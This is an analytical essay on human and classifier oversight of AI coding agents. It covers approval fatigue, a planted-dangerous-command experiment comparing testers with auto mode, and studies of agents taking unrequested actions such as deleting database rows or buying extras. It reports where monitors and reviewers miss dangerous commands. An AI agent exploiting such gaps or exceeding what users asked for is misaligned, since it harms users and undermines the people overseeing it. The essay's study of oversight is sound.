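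Fatigue also makes approvals a poor source of training data. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A mediator that learned its rules from users' clicks could learn to approve things that users accepted only because they were tired.

### One dangerous command per session

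Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. They worked on code in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

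The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a person, 943 of the 1,053 would have been blocked, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than with auto mode alone, but the person would have faced a prompt before every action.

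The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may partly reflect that people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of those still answering late in a session. Fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate was low, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Many may not have read the prompt, or may not have understood the danger.

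### Would a careful expert do better?

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a study could do any damage. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Their skill is also uncertain, because the announcement calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them developers.

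The test may also have favored the classifier. The planted commands probably had nothing to do with the testers' tasks, unlike the overeager actions that auto mode often misses. A person who knows the project has the biggest advantage over the classifier in judging those overeager actions. Anthropic, which was evaluating its own product, also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% reflects far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

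The experiment measured only recall, the share of harmful commands that testers blocked. It did not measure how many harmless commands they blocked, so a tester who denied every prompt would have scored 100% while getting no work done.

None of these problems seems likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for people who click through prompts. They matter more for someone who reads and understands every command. Such a person might catch more than 89%, but the experiment gives no evidence either way.

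Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually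 approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, 10 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the systems flag all of those. If the systems flag 160 manual sessions in total but 417 auto mode sessions, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

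Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or projects. Some "manual" sessions may have had little manual review, because a user's broad rules can let commands run without a prompt. If the model that rated the sessions missed the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, it would have missed some of the harm that the classifier let through. Auto mode sessions can also run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage and probably biases the comparison against auto mode. The comparison makes it less likely that the experiment's artificial setting produced its result, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

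### When the mediator asks a person

A mediator can pass doubtful actions to the user instead of blocking them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a trip. Seven went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

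| | Approve everything | Model asks when in doubt | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that users approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved nearly half of them. Having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Setting rules didn't help much either, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a system protects users.

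If the model had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also 3 of the 11 that the tasks required. Some approvals were also reasonable, because a user may decide that they want a $12 travel insurance policy they hadn't asked for. Approving it is much less clearly a mistake than approving a command that destroys data, so we can learn less about human error from these rates than from Anthropic's.

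A mediator that requests human review too often may also tire the reviewer it depends on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions. In one version, the reviewer caught every danger in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the more alert reviewer caught enough extra dangers to outweigh those the mediator wrongly allowed. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything also looks far too generous compared with the 17% in Anthropic's experiment.

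### People who take their time

People can add more when checking is their main task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and paid raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid answers that agreed. They then gave the raters the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences gave about 30 more correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they tested, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

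The raters helped because they did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed. The raters also had far more time, judging about 25 sentences an hour. Few programmers would spend two and a half minutes on each command.

Accuracy also depends on what the AI shows the raters. When raters received only its search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also received its reasoning and verdicts, they did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong, because they trusted it too much. If this carries over to agents, a mediator that asks someone whether to delete old branches should show the facts about each branch, such as its author, without recommending an answer.

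In a later round, the more practised raters were right 82.7% of the time without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

A clearer display doesn't guarantee more accurate checking. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their final accuracy was about the same, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

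### Who should decide what

Anthropic holds that auto mode should handle most approvals, but that users should still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Many developers want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for input, 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones.

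This division requires a way to identify high-stakes actions. If the mediator identifies them, a dangerous action that it mistakes for routine never reaches a person, as in any cascade. A fixed rule, such as asking a person before any change to a live database, prevents this for the actions it covers.

People may also be better at judging a plan than a command, because a plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user knows best, while judging a command often takes technical knowledge the user lacks. Clicking "approve" is only part of how developers supervise agents. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. According to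 The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share of sessions run with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% with experience, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

The main objection to handing over routine decisions is that people may lose the knowledge they need for the important ones. Amer and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", which showed that automation can leave operators with difficult tasks and too little support. They argue that an overseer needs the information, time and authority to question or refuse what a system does, not just an approval step. Blaming the overseer after a failure doesn't show that they had any of these.

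There is some evidence for this worry. Jain's raters became more accurate with practice, and people who never review anything don't get that practice. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code. But approving prompts without reading them teaches people very little. Reviewing the agent's changes to the code is probably better practice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed changes were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review, though they may already have been more careful.

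Who can overrule the mediator depends partly on settings. Users of auto mode can run an action that a "hard deny" rule blocks only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. A company's administrators can add such rules for all employees and can also turn auto mode off, which moves some of the power to overrule the mediator from the user to the employer.

A company that reserves certain decisions for people could test its reviewers by occasionally planting a fake request, as Anthropic did. If reviewers approve most of the fakes, the company should send them fewer requests and include better information with each, or find another way to block those actions.
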